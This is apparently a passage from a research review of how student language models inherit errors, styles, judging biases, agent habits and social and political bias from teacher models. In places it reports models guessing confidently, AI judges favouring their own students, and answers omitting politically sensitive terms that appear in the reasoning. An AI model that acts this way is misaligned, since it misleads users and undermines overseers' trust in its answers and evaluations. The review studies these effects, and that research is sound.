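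In *Misconception Acquisition Dynamics in Large Language Models*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that student models trained on one false algebra rule also got worse at types of equation to which the rule did not apply. The false rules were mistakes that school pupils make, such as turning b(cx + d) into bcx + d by forgetting to multiply the second term. Before this training, the students, which had 4 and 8 billion parameters, could solve at least 90% of the test equations. After enough worked examples of a false rule, they applied it reliably.

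Adding as few as one correct example for every four false ones restored much of the lost accuracy on unrelated equations for most rules, and the students still applied the false rule where it fitted. Overall accuracy rose from 93% to 98% in models trained on ten false rules at once. These models had to solve the equations correctly when asked to, and reproduce pupils' mistakes only when asked for those. Liu and colleagues suggest that seeing several kinds of error helped the models tell right from wrong.

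The false rule spread only when the training text showed the steps. Students that saw only the wrong final answers reproduced the intended mistake less than 30% of the time, even after 1,600 examples. A wrong answer alone does not show which step produced it. A generated textbook that explains a false rule step by step may therefore do more harm than an answer key with the same wrong answers.

These findings fit the earlier distinction between random and systematic errors. Yu and colleagues collected whatever mistakes the teacher made, while Liu and colleagues repeated a single mistake. Misra and colleagues showed that varied errors can also do serious harm, at least to a small student when most of its training solutions are corrupted.

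Misra and colleagues repaired this damage with reinforcement learning, in which the student attempts problems and training reinforces the attempts that reach the right answer. Accuracy returned to about 60% at every level of corruption. Even the student with the worst starting point finished only 1.83 points below one that had first trained on correct solutions. In one run, a student prepared with only eight three-line sums with false results reached 69.3%. The researchers conclude that the worked solutions had mainly taught the format, and that reinforcement learning supplied the reasoning. However, the method needs an answer key, which most sentences in a medical explanation do not have.

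### Better answers with worse explanations

A student model can score higher on an exam while its explanations get worse. Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-8B on explanations that a much larger DeepSeek model had written for questions from American medical exams. The student's accuracy, measured by majority vote over 64 attempts, rose from 74.7% to 84.1%. But another model judged 50.3% of the steps in its explanations to contain a factual error, up from 30.6% before training.

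The same judge found errors in only 17.3% of the teacher's steps, so the student had not simply copied these errors. In one example, the student chose the right answer but confused the kidney's ability to dilute urine with its ability to concentrate it. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the student learned to write like an expert without the knowledge to support every claim. Selecting explanations by their final answer would not solve the problem, because the share of faulty steps rose from 22.1% to 37.5% even on questions that the student got right both before and after training.

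The measured error rate depends on the judge, but it rose with every judge the researchers tried. Two clinical experts also labelled 450 steps without knowing which model had written them. One found that the error rate rose from 22.8% to 35.8%, and the other from 23.7% to 36.6%. The rate rose less in larger students. Mistral-7B, a weaker student, made fewer errors after training, apparently because it had so much to learn from the explanations.

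Part of the damage came from the 4.3% of explanations in which the teacher had seen the right answer and argued towards it. The increase was about a quarter smaller in a student trained without them. In mathematics, *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) also links most of the harm from such training data to solutions that state the known answer early. Removing those solutions helped, but generating solutions without giving the teacher the answer worked better.

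*Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025) separates steps from answers more directly. Students trained on wrong steps followed by right answers gave final answers at least as good as those of students trained on right steps. Their own steps were less accurate, but a test that scores only answers would still rank these students highly.

### How a student learns to guess

Suppose a teacher can answer 95% of a set of medical questions and writes "I don't know" for the other 5%. Its student can answer only 60%. If the student matches its training text, it too writes "I don't know" 5% of the time, although it lacks the answer to 40% of the questions. At least 35% of its replies are then guesses. The teacher's text contains no example of what the student should do when only the student lacks the answer.

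Format is also easier to learn than facts. The phrase "the recommended dose is" might appear in thousands of training answers, while the dose of a rare drug appears in only one. When asked about another rare drug, the student may write the phrase and then an arbitrary number.

*On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (2026) describes a task in which a student had to look up a series of numbers from memory, with each lookup depending on the last. A student trained with reverse KL always followed the right format, but when tested on facts it had not learned, it got most of the numbers wrong, such as writing 0135 instead of 8135. Forward KL taught the student the missing facts, so the failure depended on the training method.

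In *Fine-Tuned Thoughts* (2025), student models trained to answer questions about industrial machinery became more likely to choose a single answer instead of several, which also made them slightly more likely to choose a single wrong one. Hosen's student model for study advice also gave more false information than the unmodified model.

*Distillation Traps and Guards* (Zhan, Jing and colleagues, 2026) proposes that overconfidence passes from teacher to student. Reinforcement learning often rewards a right answer but penalises a wrong one no more than an admission of ignorance, so guessing raises the expected reward. A student trained on the resulting teacher's text or probabilities would then learn to guess too.

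Their evidence comes from teachers that they deliberately made hard to distil, by rewarding each one for solving tasks while moving its output away from that of a small model. The teachers stayed accurate, but their students did much worse. On common-sense questions, one student's accuracy fell from 74.4% to 26.3%, while its teacher scored 83.9%. The failing students often wrote fluent but false answers. Others reached a correct result, began to check it and then switched to a wrong one.

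Zhan and colleagues hypothesize that overconfidence passes from teacher to student, but their experiments do not isolate this effect. They cite a large gap between how often the right answer appeared at least once in 16 attempts and how often it won a majority vote. On one hard knowledge test, those figures for a failing student were 42.8% and 9.0% before distillation and 38.8% and 4.5% after it, so the gap was about as large without the teacher. A stronger test would compare students of two equally accurate teachers, only one of which had learned to guess.

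### Clinical models retrained on their own output

A student's text can become the next model's training data. This could happen unintentionally in hospitals if models draft patient records and developers later train on those records. He, Xiang and colleagues (2026) simulated this process in *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*. They fine-tuned a model on real medical text, then had it write a synthetic corpus to train the next model, and repeated this for four further generations. Each generation started from the same general pretrained model, so the decline they found came from the training text and not from repeated training of one model.

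The largest experiment used 216,307 chest X-ray reports and GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. The generated vocabulary shrank from 12,078 different words to about 200, and 95% of the final reports followed a narrow template. Masses, nodules and fractures no longer appeared in the sample the researchers checked. The remaining reports mostly described common conditions, such as pneumonia and an enlarged heart.

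The much larger Qwen3-8B deteriorated in a different way when the researchers retrained it on 1,000 records of glaucoma patients. Its vocabulary grew from 11,195 to 37,456 words, but mostly through irrelevant words, so a count of different words would have wrongly suggested an improvement. Terms for procedures, such as eye operations and laser treatments, fell by 62.9%, and terms for the types of glaucoma fell by 78.5%.

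Even real images did not prevent the decline. Another model wrote reports on 9,781 real X-rays but was trained on its predecessor's reports. The share of reports that gave the all-clear despite a serious finding rose from 13.3% to 40.3%. The rate of invented findings stayed at about 20%, so the main change was that the model omitted more findings. Some results are hard to reconcile. In one place the paper reports that detection of collapsed lungs fell from 82% to 30%, and in another that it rose from 34.2% to 95.2%.

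Two doctors edited 100 generated discharge summaries until they were fit for use. They rewrote 56.8% of the text from the model trained on real summaries and 87.6% of the text from the last two generations of models.

He and colleagues then tested whether real data could prevent this, using GPT-2 and 5,000 X-ray reports per generation. They measured perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts a text. A perplexity of 8 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens.

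| Real reports in each round | Perplexity on real reports after four generations |
|---|---|
| 0% | 211.5 |
| 25% | 8.2 |
| 50% | 6.8 |
| 75% | 6.2 |

Mixing in a quarter of real data therefore prevented most of the loss in the ability to predict real reports, but it did not keep the generated reports varied. They contained only 43 different words, compared with 62 without any real data. Selecting real reports with unusual content, and synthetic ones close to the real data, raised this to 93. Adding more synthetic text did not make up for the lack of real text. When the researchers increased the corpus to 25,000 reports by the last generation, perplexity was 346.6, though results without real data varied so much that this may not be a genuine deterioration.

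### Why rare cases disappear

Chance alone can remove a rare finding. Suppose each student model learns the proportions in its training text exactly and generates 5,000 reports to train the next model. A finding with a frequency of one in 5,000 will appear in one of those reports on average, but there is about a 37% chance (e⁻¹) that it will appear in none. In that case, the next model has no examples to learn from, and the finding is lost permanently unless general pretraining restores it.

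If the finding survives, it faces the same risk in the next round. Let m be the number of reports expected to mention it in the first synthetic corpus. The chance that it has vanished after t rounds is

(qₜ)ᵐ, where q₁ = e⁻¹ and qₜ = e^(qₜ₋₁ − 1)

| Expected mentions (m) | Gone after 1 round | After 2 rounds | After 4 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 53% | 69% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 4% | 15% |
| 20 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

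Chance cannot account for most of the loss in the large X-ray experiment. A finding present in one in a thousand of the 216,307 reports would appear about 216 times, so chance would almost never eliminate it in four rounds. The models must also have written about rare findings less often than their training text did. If each generation mentions a finding only 70% as often as the text it learned from, the rate after four generations is 0.7⁴, or 24% of the original. In the experiment with 5,000 reports and no real data, the last generation's perplexity on its own text was only 1.08, which means that almost every next word was nearly certain and the model was unlikely to write anything unusual.

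### Replacing human data or adding to it

Model collapse is the progressive decline of models trained on generated text. The best-known early demonstration is *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, by Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024). They fine-tuned a small language model over several generations, training each generation on text from the previous one, and quality declined. Keeping 10% of the original human text in each round greatly reduced the decline.

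Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that developers do not normally throw away their old data. In their experiments, models got worse when each synthetic corpus replaced the previous one, but not when the researchers added each new corpus to the human data and all the earlier synthetic text.

Linear regression shows why this matters. Suppose a model estimates a slope from n human examples, and the noise in the data gives the estimate a variance of 1/n. It then labels n new examples, with fresh noise, for the next model. If these replace the old data, each round adds another 1/n, and the variance after t rounds is t/n. If developers keep everything, the newest data make up only 1/t of the total in round t. Their noise then moves the estimate only 1/t as far, which adds 1/(t²n). The variance is

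(1/n)(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/t²)

which never exceeds about 1.64/n, however many rounds follow.

If the error is instead systematic, so that every synthetic corpus shifts the slope upwards by b relative to the model that generated it, the total shift after t rounds with replacement is (t − 1)b. With accumulation it is b(1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/t), which grows slowly but without limit.

| Rounds | Variance, replacing (× 1/n) | Variance, accumulating (× 1/n) | Systematic shift, replacing (× b) | Systematic shift, accumulating (× b) |
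|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 1.42 | 3 | 1.08 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.55 | 9 | 1.93 |
| 100 | 100 | 1.63 | 99 | 4.19 |

Keeping the human data therefore protects well against random errors but only slows the growth of systematic ones. In a related objection, Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) proved in *Strong Model Collapse* that, for a regression model, even a small, fixed share of synthetic data can stop performance from improving as the training set grows. They count this as collapse, whereas Gerstgrasser and colleagues were concerned with errors that grow from one generation to the next.

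The experimental results are compatible, since replacement and accumulation are different procedures. Which one is closer to practice is still an open question. The main experiments of He and colleagues used complete replacement, which they acknowledge contaminates the data faster than would happen in practice. Their experiments that mixed real and synthetic data fall between the two procedures, because the share of real reports stayed fixed. They recommend at least 50% to 75% real data but expect the right share to vary between uses.

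Keeping old human data in the training set also helps only with subjects those data cover, so an archive of old hospital notes would not dilute a model's mistakes about a drug approved last year.

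## How writing style and habits of judgement carry over

Style is easier for a student to learn than facts because it recurs in nearly every training example. All 200 answers sampled from the open model Llama 3.3 for *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) had headings of the form "Step 1", with an average of 7.26 per answer. At that rate, 30,000 answers would contain about 218,000 such headings. These headings fit almost any question, so each example pushes the student's parameters in the same direction, whereas most facts fit only a few questions.

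### Students that write alike

*Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how much student models come to share a style. A classifier could tell the answers of Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 apart 96.5% of the time. After both models had trained on the same ChatGPT dialogues, its accuracy fell to 59.8%, where guessing would give 50%. Training both models on human dialogues might also have made them more alike, but the experiment did not include that control.

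To isolate the teacher's effect, a second experiment trained two copies of Qwen2.5-7B on answers to the same prompts, one on Llama's and the other on Gemma's. The classifier told these students apart 98.9% of the time.

A model's style includes its word choice, layout and grammatical patterns as well as its stock phrases. A classifier identified which of five commercial chat models had written an answer 88.9% of the time after researchers shuffled the words, and 73.1% of the time when only the layout remained, compared with 20% for guessing. Accuracy stayed above 90% when another model paraphrased the answers. Students also reproduce their teachers' typical sequences of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech, and *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) uses these sequences to identify the teacher.

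Models trained on exactly the same data can still differ in style. Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025), in *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, could tell such models apart even when they differed only in size, training settings or random seed.

### Students that move away from their teachers

*LLM See, LLM Do* (Shimabucoro, Ruder and colleagues, 2024), an early systematic study, found that training on a teacher's text can change a student without making it more like the teacher. The researchers had Llama 2 7B and the larger Mixtral answer 52,000 everyday prompts, then trained Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and Mixtral on each set of answers. The table shows averages over answers to 100 test prompts, before and after training, with the teacher's score in brackets. Reading difficulty is the Gunning fog index, which rises with longer sentences and words. Lexical diversity rises when a text repeats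 fewer words.

| Student and teacher | Length in tokens | Reading difficulty | Lexical diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, taught by Mixtral | 197 → 330 (148) | 12.86 → 13.76 (13.79) | 56.4 → 55.8 (55.5) |
| Mixtral, taught by Llama 2 7B | 148 → 346 (197) | 13.79 → 12.85 (12.86) | 55.5 → 56.2 (56.4) |
| Llama 2 13B, taught by Mixtral | 199 → 285 (148) | 12.39 → 13.46 (13.79) | 55.2 → 58.7 (55.5) |
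| Llama 2 13B, taught by Llama 2 7B | 199 → 257 (197) | 12.39 → 12.19 (12.86) | 55.2 → 62.4 (56.4) |

In the first two rows, the students matched their teachers' reading difficulty almost exactly, but their answers grew by 68% and 134%, which made them far longer than either teacher's. Llama 2 7B would have written shorter answers if it had copied Mixtral's length. Models trained on their own answers wrote slightly less than before, and their lexical diversity rose by 13% and 16%.

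Toxicity rose in five of the six student-teacher combinations. Shimabucoro and colleagues gave each model prompts chosen to provoke toxic replies and scored the worst of 25 replies on a scale from 0 to 100. Mixtral's average rose from 65.2 to 86.5 after training on text from Llama 2 7B, which scored 71.7. They suggest that training on harmless instructions undoes some of the students' earlier safety training. If so, the increase is a side effect of fine-tuning and not a trait inherited from the teacher.

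Social bias also changed in unexpected ways. It was scored on questions that give too little information for an answer, where a score of 0 means that a model does not favour stereotypes. Llama 2 13B's score for disability rose from 7.7 to 13.9 after training on text from Llama 2 7B, whose own score was 5.7. With the same teacher, Mixtral's total score across six categories fell by 36%. The study lists calibration, meaning how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, among its measures but gives no results for it.

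Later studies also found mixed effects. *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026) trained students with under a billion parameters to summarise and label texts. Students of a teacher trained to reason wrote better summaries than students of an equally large teacher without that training. In *Constitutional On-Policy Safe Distillation* (2026), the teacher graded the student's own text. One teacher wrote long and varied answers, but its student's answers became much less varied.

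### Learning to judge like the teacher

Training a student only to write answers can change how it judges other models' answers. Shimabucoro and colleagues showed models pairs of answers and asked which was better. After training on Mixtral's text, Llama 2 7B agreed with Mixtral's choices up to 13.2% more often. It also agreed with human judges more often (56.5% of the time, up from 51.9%), but it chose the longer answer more often. After training on Llama 2's text, Mixtral agreed with human judges less often (57.4% of the time, down from 67.3%).

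Each student also became more favourable to answers from its teacher's family. Mixtral's preference for Llama 2 answers rose by 4.4 percentage points, and Llama 2's preference for Mixtral answers rose by 2.3 points. The shifts were modest, and the model a student started from still influenced its judgements more than the teacher's text did.

### Judges that favour related students

Teachers also favour their own students when judging them. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, trained students on 30,000 answers each from GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3, then had the teachers judge the students against each other. For example, if Gemini gives its own student a win rate of 62% against GPT-4o's student, and GPT-4o gives Gemini's student only 38%, the average is 50%. Gemini's figure is 12 points above that average, an excess of 24%. The preference leakage score is the mean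 of this excess for the two teachers. Both teachers judge the same answers, so a high score cannot simply mean that one student is better.

For Mistral-7B students, the score was 23.6% when the teachers were GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% when they were Llama and Gemini, and about zero when they were GPT-4o and Llama. Qwen students showed the same pattern. The bias therefore depends on the pair of teachers, perhaps because GPT-4o and Llama have similar preferences.

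Li and colleagues also varied how closely the judge was related to the teacher, using the GPT-4o and Gemini pair. The score was 8.9% when the judge was a different model from the same series as the teacher and 2.8% when it came from a more distant series in the same family. The score rose with the share of synthetic data, with no clear threshold below which the bias disappeared.

The judges could not reliably recognise their own students' answers, so the bias did not depend on recognising them. Style explains part of it. When the experiment used a newer Gemini judge, having another model rewrite the answers to neutralise their style reduced the score for the GPT and Gemini pair from 17.5% to 9.0%. Removing the layout reduced it to 9.8%.

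More recent studies have found similar favouritism between models of the same family, even when neither taught the other. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) compared four families of open models, with no judge assessing its own answers. Comparing how each judge treated its own family and other families gave a bias of 16.0 percentage points for Qwen and −0.4 for Yi, but these figures partly reflected quality, because Qwen's answers were better and Yi's were worse. When the researchers instead compared how different judges treated the same family's answers, Qwen and Yi both showed a bias of 7.6 points, and the four families ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points.

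Judges also assigned about twice the probability per token to text from their own family. Controlling for how predictable the text was to the judge reduced the estimated family effect by 61%. This is a correlation, but it suggests why teachers might favour their students, since training on a teacher's text teaches a student to write text that the teacher would find probable.

Models also favour their own answers when judging medical responses. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight recent models answer 620 questions from practising doctors and rank all the answers. Each model ranked its own answers higher than the other judges did, by an average of 1.22 places out of eight. Hiding the models' names did not prevent the bias, and showing them reduced it slightly. An answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher on average. Doctors had not finished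 reviewing the answers, so the study measures bias relative to other models, not expert opinion.

Other studies found little or no family bias. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), which tested an AI coach for dental hygiene, no judge met the researchers' criterion for favouring a student from its own family. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found same-family preferences of 3.8% and 2.6%. The size of the effect evidently depends on the models and the task.

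A judge that shares the teacher's preferences can hide faults the student inherited. If a teacher states uncertain diagnoses too confidently, its student may do the same, and a related judge may give the student a higher score for its confident tone. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) points out that agreement between related models is therefore not independent verification. A judge from another model family helps reduce favouritism, but Hossain and colleagues found that it may still share the teacher's factual errors.

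### Inherited working procedures

Agents are models that carry out tasks in steps, for example by searching files, editing code and running tests. They can inherit the order and choice of these steps. Oderinwale (2026), in *Agent trajectories as programs*, compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with SWE-agent-LM-32B, a coding agent trained on Claude's recorded runs. The comparison uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence between two agents' distributions of actions, p and q:

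JSD(p, q) = H((p + q)/2) − ½H(p) − ½H(q)

where H(p) = −Σ p(v) log₂ p(v) is the entropy, which measures how varied an agent's actions are. The divergence is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no actions in common. It was 0.25 between teacher and student, compared with 0.52 between different generations of the same model family.

The student used the teacher's full range of actions, but the entropy of its choices was 0.41 bits lower, roughly equivalent to choosing among a quarter fewer equally likely actions. Both agents' most distinctive habit was to create a file and then run a test.

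The evidence is weak for Oderinwale's suggestion that imitating the teacher's procedure could help students succeed. The student shared 20.4% of the teacher's characteristic tool patterns in successful runs and 19.3% in failed ones, and easier tasks might explain such a small difference. The study also has no baseline student, and both agents used the same software for calling tools, which could have made them more alike.

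In *When Agents Look the Same*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen model on 200 customer-service runs by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and measured its similarity to Claude before and after. Their measure compares agents' use of optional tools, such as an extra lookup of a customer's email address, and habits such as checking the result of a change. Similarity to Claude rose from 0.59 to 0.72, while similarity to DeepSeek R1, which had not taught the student, fell from 0.64 to 0.59. A cruder measure that also counted the steps every successful agent must take rose by about the same amount for both models. Without the comparison with DeepSeek, general improvement could have been mistaken for habits inherited from Claude.

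The same study found that Kimi-K2, a model from Moonshot, was about as similar to Claude in some respects as Anthropic's own models were to each other. Training on Claude's output could explain this, but so could similar training methods.

A habit that is harmless in a teacher model can make its student fail. The agents in *Hybrid-Gym* (2026) learned from successful runs by o3-mini, an OpenAI model that often put its reasoning and its tool calls in separate turns. One student learned to write only the reasoning and stopped calling tools. When the researchers joined each piece of reasoning to the action that followed it, the same runs became useful training data. In *SWE-OPD* (2026), fine-tuning a coding agent on a larger model's unfiltered runs lowered its scores on three benchmarks by 1.4% to 3.1%.

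### What a house style might do to a specialised field

If most models in a field learn from one teacher, their documents are likely to become more alike. The classifier experiments support this directly. In an extreme case that He and colleagues observed, 95% of generated X-ray reports came to follow a narrow template after several generations of training on generated text. A single round may have a much smaller effect.

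The evidence on vocabulary is mixed. He et al. found that specialist terms disappeared over several generations, but lexical diversity did not fall noticeably in any of the student models Shimabucoro et al. studied. Shimabucoro et al. measured repetition within a text, which would not detect a field's gradual loss of rare terms if each document still used varied words.

The loss of hedging is more speculative. Radiologists use phrases such as "cannot exclude" to show how sure they are, and a teacher that usually writes direct statements could train students to leave them out. The French rewrite that turned a shop's opinion into "validated" advice shows that a generator can remove hedging, but one example is not enough to tell how often this happens or whether students copy it. A proper test would have experts, the teacher, the student and a baseline student answer the same cases, then count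 such phrases in their answers. A fixed document structure might also cause writers to omit findings that fit none of its headings, but this too is conjecture.

### Selecting samples for wanted properties

Developers can influence what a student inherits by choosing among several answers to each prompt. Shimabucoro and colleagues call this active inheritance. They scored each answer for one property, such as lexical diversity, and kept only the best. The candidates were either ten answers from Llama 2 7B or one answer from each of five models. Each cell in the table shows the student's score before training, after training on randomly chosen answers and after training on selected ones.

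| Student and source of answers | Length in tokens | Lexical diversity | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, one model | 196 / 184 / 211 | 56.4 / 63.1 / 72.9 | 71.7 / 68.1 / 50.7 |
| Mixtral, one model | 148 / 290 / 313 | 55.5 / 67.7 / 79.4 | 65.2 / 70.3 / 43.2 |
| Llama 2 7B, five models | 196 / 344 / 326 | 56.4 / 53.8 / 60.9 | 71.7 / 70.5 / 42.7 |
| Mixtral, five models | 148 / 303 / 321 | 55.5 / 55.9 / 64.2 | 65.2 / 72.6 / 42.5 |

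Selection clearly reduced toxicity and increased lexical diversity. It contributed little to the increase in length, since random answers produced most or all of that increase in three of the four cases. Mixtral also lost some general ability, with its average score on seven standard tests falling from 70.2% to between 66.1% and 68.7%.

The method works only for properties that a program can score reliably. It is much harder to score whether a medical answer is true or suitably cautious. Selecting for one property may also change others that nobody is measuring.

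Another approach tries to keep the teacher's style out of the training text. *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?* (2026) proposes having the teacher and student take turns writing each example. The teacher writes the parts that carry the reasoning, and the student writes the parts that are mainly stylistic.

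## Inherited social bias and values

Researchers measure social bias as a difference between groups, for example when a model recommends lower salaries for women than for men with similar qualifications. To find how much of the difference comes from a teacher's text, they can compare the student with a baseline student. For a test of accuracy A,

inherited bias = (A_men − A_women) in the student − (A_men − A_women) in the baseline student

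Suppose a baseline student makes correct predictions for 90% of men and 88% of women, and a student trained on the teacher's text does so for 92% of men and 85% of women. Average accuracy falls only from 89% to 88.5%, but the gap between men and women grows from 2 points to 7, so the inherited bias is 5 points.

In this research, a value is a stable position on a question without a factual answer, such as whether a country should admit more immigrants. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) asked models 550 such questions on 11 topics, five times each. GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer was supportive, neutral or opposed, and the researchers averaged these probabilities by topic to get each tested model's position. They checked 100 answers by hand and agreed with GPT-4o on 92%.

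Similar answers from a teacher and student on one version of a political questionnaire are weak evidence of inheritance, because a model's position may not be stable when the test changes slightly. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) found that rewording the prompt significantly changed models' scores on one popular questionnaire.

### How generated text expresses values without stating them

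A model that writes a biography has to make the person a man or a woman, even when the prompt doesn't specify a gender. In *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 3.1 for biographies of people in six professions, using prompts that didn't mention gender. It wrote more biographies of women than of men for most of the professions, including software engineering, and more of men only for architects.

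Generators can also leave out some groups' perspectives. *C-Mining* (2026) warns that when developers ask a model to expand a few examples from a particular culture into a larger corpus, the text tends to fall back on dominant Western perspectives. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) adds that such text simulates a community's judgements without input from its members, and may repeat the generator's stereotypes about them.

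Text can convey an attitude through emphasis even if every statement in it is defensible. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) had Claude Opus 4 write 50 pieces of advice and marketing copy for food supplements. Research supported every claim, and every dose was within the range tested in studies, but the text stressed whatever favoured the product. After training on this text, GPT-4.1 scored 0.59 out of 1 for challenging users' dangerous delusions, down from 0.74.

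Refusals and omissions can express political values. According to *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026), models developed in China are more likely to refuse a request about China than an otherwise identical request about a foreign or fictional country. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1's reasoning often mentioned politically sensitive terms that its answer left out. A student trained only on the answers would not see those terms.

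A teacher model's bias can also depend on the language of the corpus it generates. In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026), six of eight models that answered politically sensitive questions factually in English refused to answer or gave slanted answers in Chinese. One of them, GLM-Z1, answered all 32 English questions accurately but refused to discuss the Tiananmen Square protests, censorship and Hong Kong in Chinese. Auditing its English text would therefore provide little information about a Chinese corpus it generated.

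### The bias inheritance experiments

Li and colleagues use the term bias inheritance for the spread and growth of bias through generated training data. They prompted models in six ways to produce biased text, mixed it with real text, trained models on the mixture and tested them. The table shows the kinds of biography they requested to study gender bias.

| How the prompt conveys identity | One person | The more outstanding of two colleagues |
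|---|---|---|
| One stated attribute | A female professor | A man and a woman |
| Several stated attributes | A 40-year-old man influenced by Portuguese culture | Two people of stated age, gender and culture |
| A name | Someone called João | Two named people |

For further comparison, the researchers used neutral prompts that named only the profession. To study cultural bias, they had the model answer survey questions as someone influenced by Arabic, Chinese, Portuguese or Spanish culture. They also had it judge which of two people from different cultures would agree more with a statement.

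The real text consisted of biographies, half of them about women, and people's answers to international surveys. The training sets had 3,600 examples for gender and 2,833 for culture, and 0, 5, 10, 20 or 50% of each set was synthetic. In the main experiments, Llama 3.1 8B trained on text it had generated.

In the gender tests, students had to identify the profession in each of 1,800 real biographies, recommend salaries and choose whom to hire from eight names. The names belonged to a man and a woman from each of the four cultures, and the prompt described all the candidates as similarly qualified.

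Students became more accurate on men's biographies and less accurate on women's with every type of prompt and every share of synthetic data. Prompts that compared two people did more harm than prompts about one person. Recommended salaries rose for both sexes but more for men, except when the prompts had compared two named people. In the hiring test, students chose Spanish candidates more often, especially men, and Arabic candidates less often.

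The neutral prompts led to the largest disparities in hiring, so a developer can get biased results without asking for biased text. Counting the men and women in the corpus would not have shown which group would be disadvantaged, because Llama wrote mostly about women in response to these prompts.

The cultural tests used 16 public data sets with 16,980 examples. Some tasks, such as detecting spam, vulgar language or hate speech, were only indirectly related to the biases in the training text. Students generally did better on these when 10% or 20% of their training data was synthetic, and on the Spanish data even at 50%. Other tasks, such as detecting misogyny, homophobia or insults, directly concerned prejudice. Scores on these fell even at small synthetic shares and kept falling as the share rose. At shares of 20% and 50%, students used more negative adjectives in stories about Arabic characters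 and fewer in stories about Spanish characters.

Other student models shifted in opposite directions after training on the same kind of biased text. Four Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters raised men's salaries more than women's, and the gap was generally wider in the larger models. But GPT-4o-mini lowered men's salaries, raised women's and recommended more women for jobs after training on 89,600 biographies, half of them generated. A DeepSeek model distilled from R1 also shifted in women's favour. Li and colleagues suggest that earlier training for fairness made GPT-4o-mini more sensitive to gender bias.

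These experiments show how biased text can affect a model, but they don't measure how much bias an ordinary teacher passes on. The prompts induced most of the bias, and the models trained on their own output. The experiments also had no unbiased teacher writing biographies that treated men and women alike for comparison, so some of the changes may come from the generated text's style or the 100-word length specified in the prompts.

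### How bias grows over rounds

Li and colleagues also ran the process for several rounds, each time mixing fresh real biographies with an equal amount of text generated from the neutral prompts. Recommended salaries rose for men and fell for women, and students chose Arabic candidates less and less often. Accuracy in identifying professions eventually fell for men as well as women.

A simple calculation shows how the synthetic share affects this growth. Suppose that real text is unbiased, that each student copies the average bias of its training text and that each model adds a further bias b when it writes. The bias after t rounds is

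sₜ = γ(sₜ₋₁ + b), with s₀ = 0

which approaches γb/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.5, the bias is 0.5b after one round and 0.75b after two, and it never exceeds b. At γ = 0.9 the limit is 9b, and at γ = 1 there is no limit. Fresh real data can therefore stop a bias from growing indefinitely, but do not remove it. The calculation does not explain the loss of accuracy for both sexes, which suggests that the generated text also did more general damage.

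### Attempts to reduce inherited bias

Li and colleagues tried three remedies. One was to put a warning before each generated text that it might contain bias. Another was to mask the words that revealed a person's group, by replacing names and cultural labels with a placeholder and "he" or "she" with "they". The last added a term to the training loss:

L_align = ‖mean φ(real) − mean φ(generated)‖²

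Here φ is the model's internal representation of a text, a list of numbers. The term penalises the model when its average representation of real text differs from its average representation of generated text. But two sets of text can have the same average representation and still differ in which professions they associate with women.

All three remedies reduced the loss of accuracy on women's biographies, and the warning worked best overall. It worked less well when generated text made up only 5% of the data and compared a man with a woman, perhaps because the warning drew attention to the contrast. For salaries and hiring, the added loss term worked best, but it did not fully repair the damage from some types of bias when half the data was generated. In the hiring test, the warning helped only modestly, and only when 5% of the data was generated.

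Masking was generally the weakest remedy for gender bias, since a biography can suggest a person's gender in many other ways. In GPT-4o-mini, where the generated text had disadvantaged men, masking raised men's salaries and hiring rates but did not close the gap. None of the remedies worked consistently for cultural bias. When the prompt only assigned the model a culture, the generated examples had the same questions as the real ones but different answers, and no remedy helped much.

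Using a debiased teacher may not solve the problem either. *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* (2025) tested eight debiasing methods and found that ordinary distillation did not reliably preserve their benefits. Students often relied more than their teachers on cues that happened to accompany the right answer. The benefits carried over best when teacher and student were similar in size. Adding more varied training data, distilling repeatedly or starting the student from the teacher's parameters also helped.

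### Political positions

Student models can acquire political positions from training data that nobody meant to be political. Bhatia and colleagues trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models on two popular datasets, WildChat and Alpaca. WildChat contains real users' conversations with GPT-3.5, and Alpaca consists of generated instructions and answers. Among examples related to the study's 11 topics, 72.3% of WildChat's were neutral, while 67% of Alpaca's were supportive.

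The students moved towards these profiles. On immigration, training on WildChat raised the probability of a neutral answer from the smallest Llama model by 0.38, with most of the change in the first tenth of training. Training on Alpaca raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15 and of a neutral answer by only 0.01. Later training on pairs of better and worse answers hardly changed these positions, because both answers in a pair usually expressed a similar stance.

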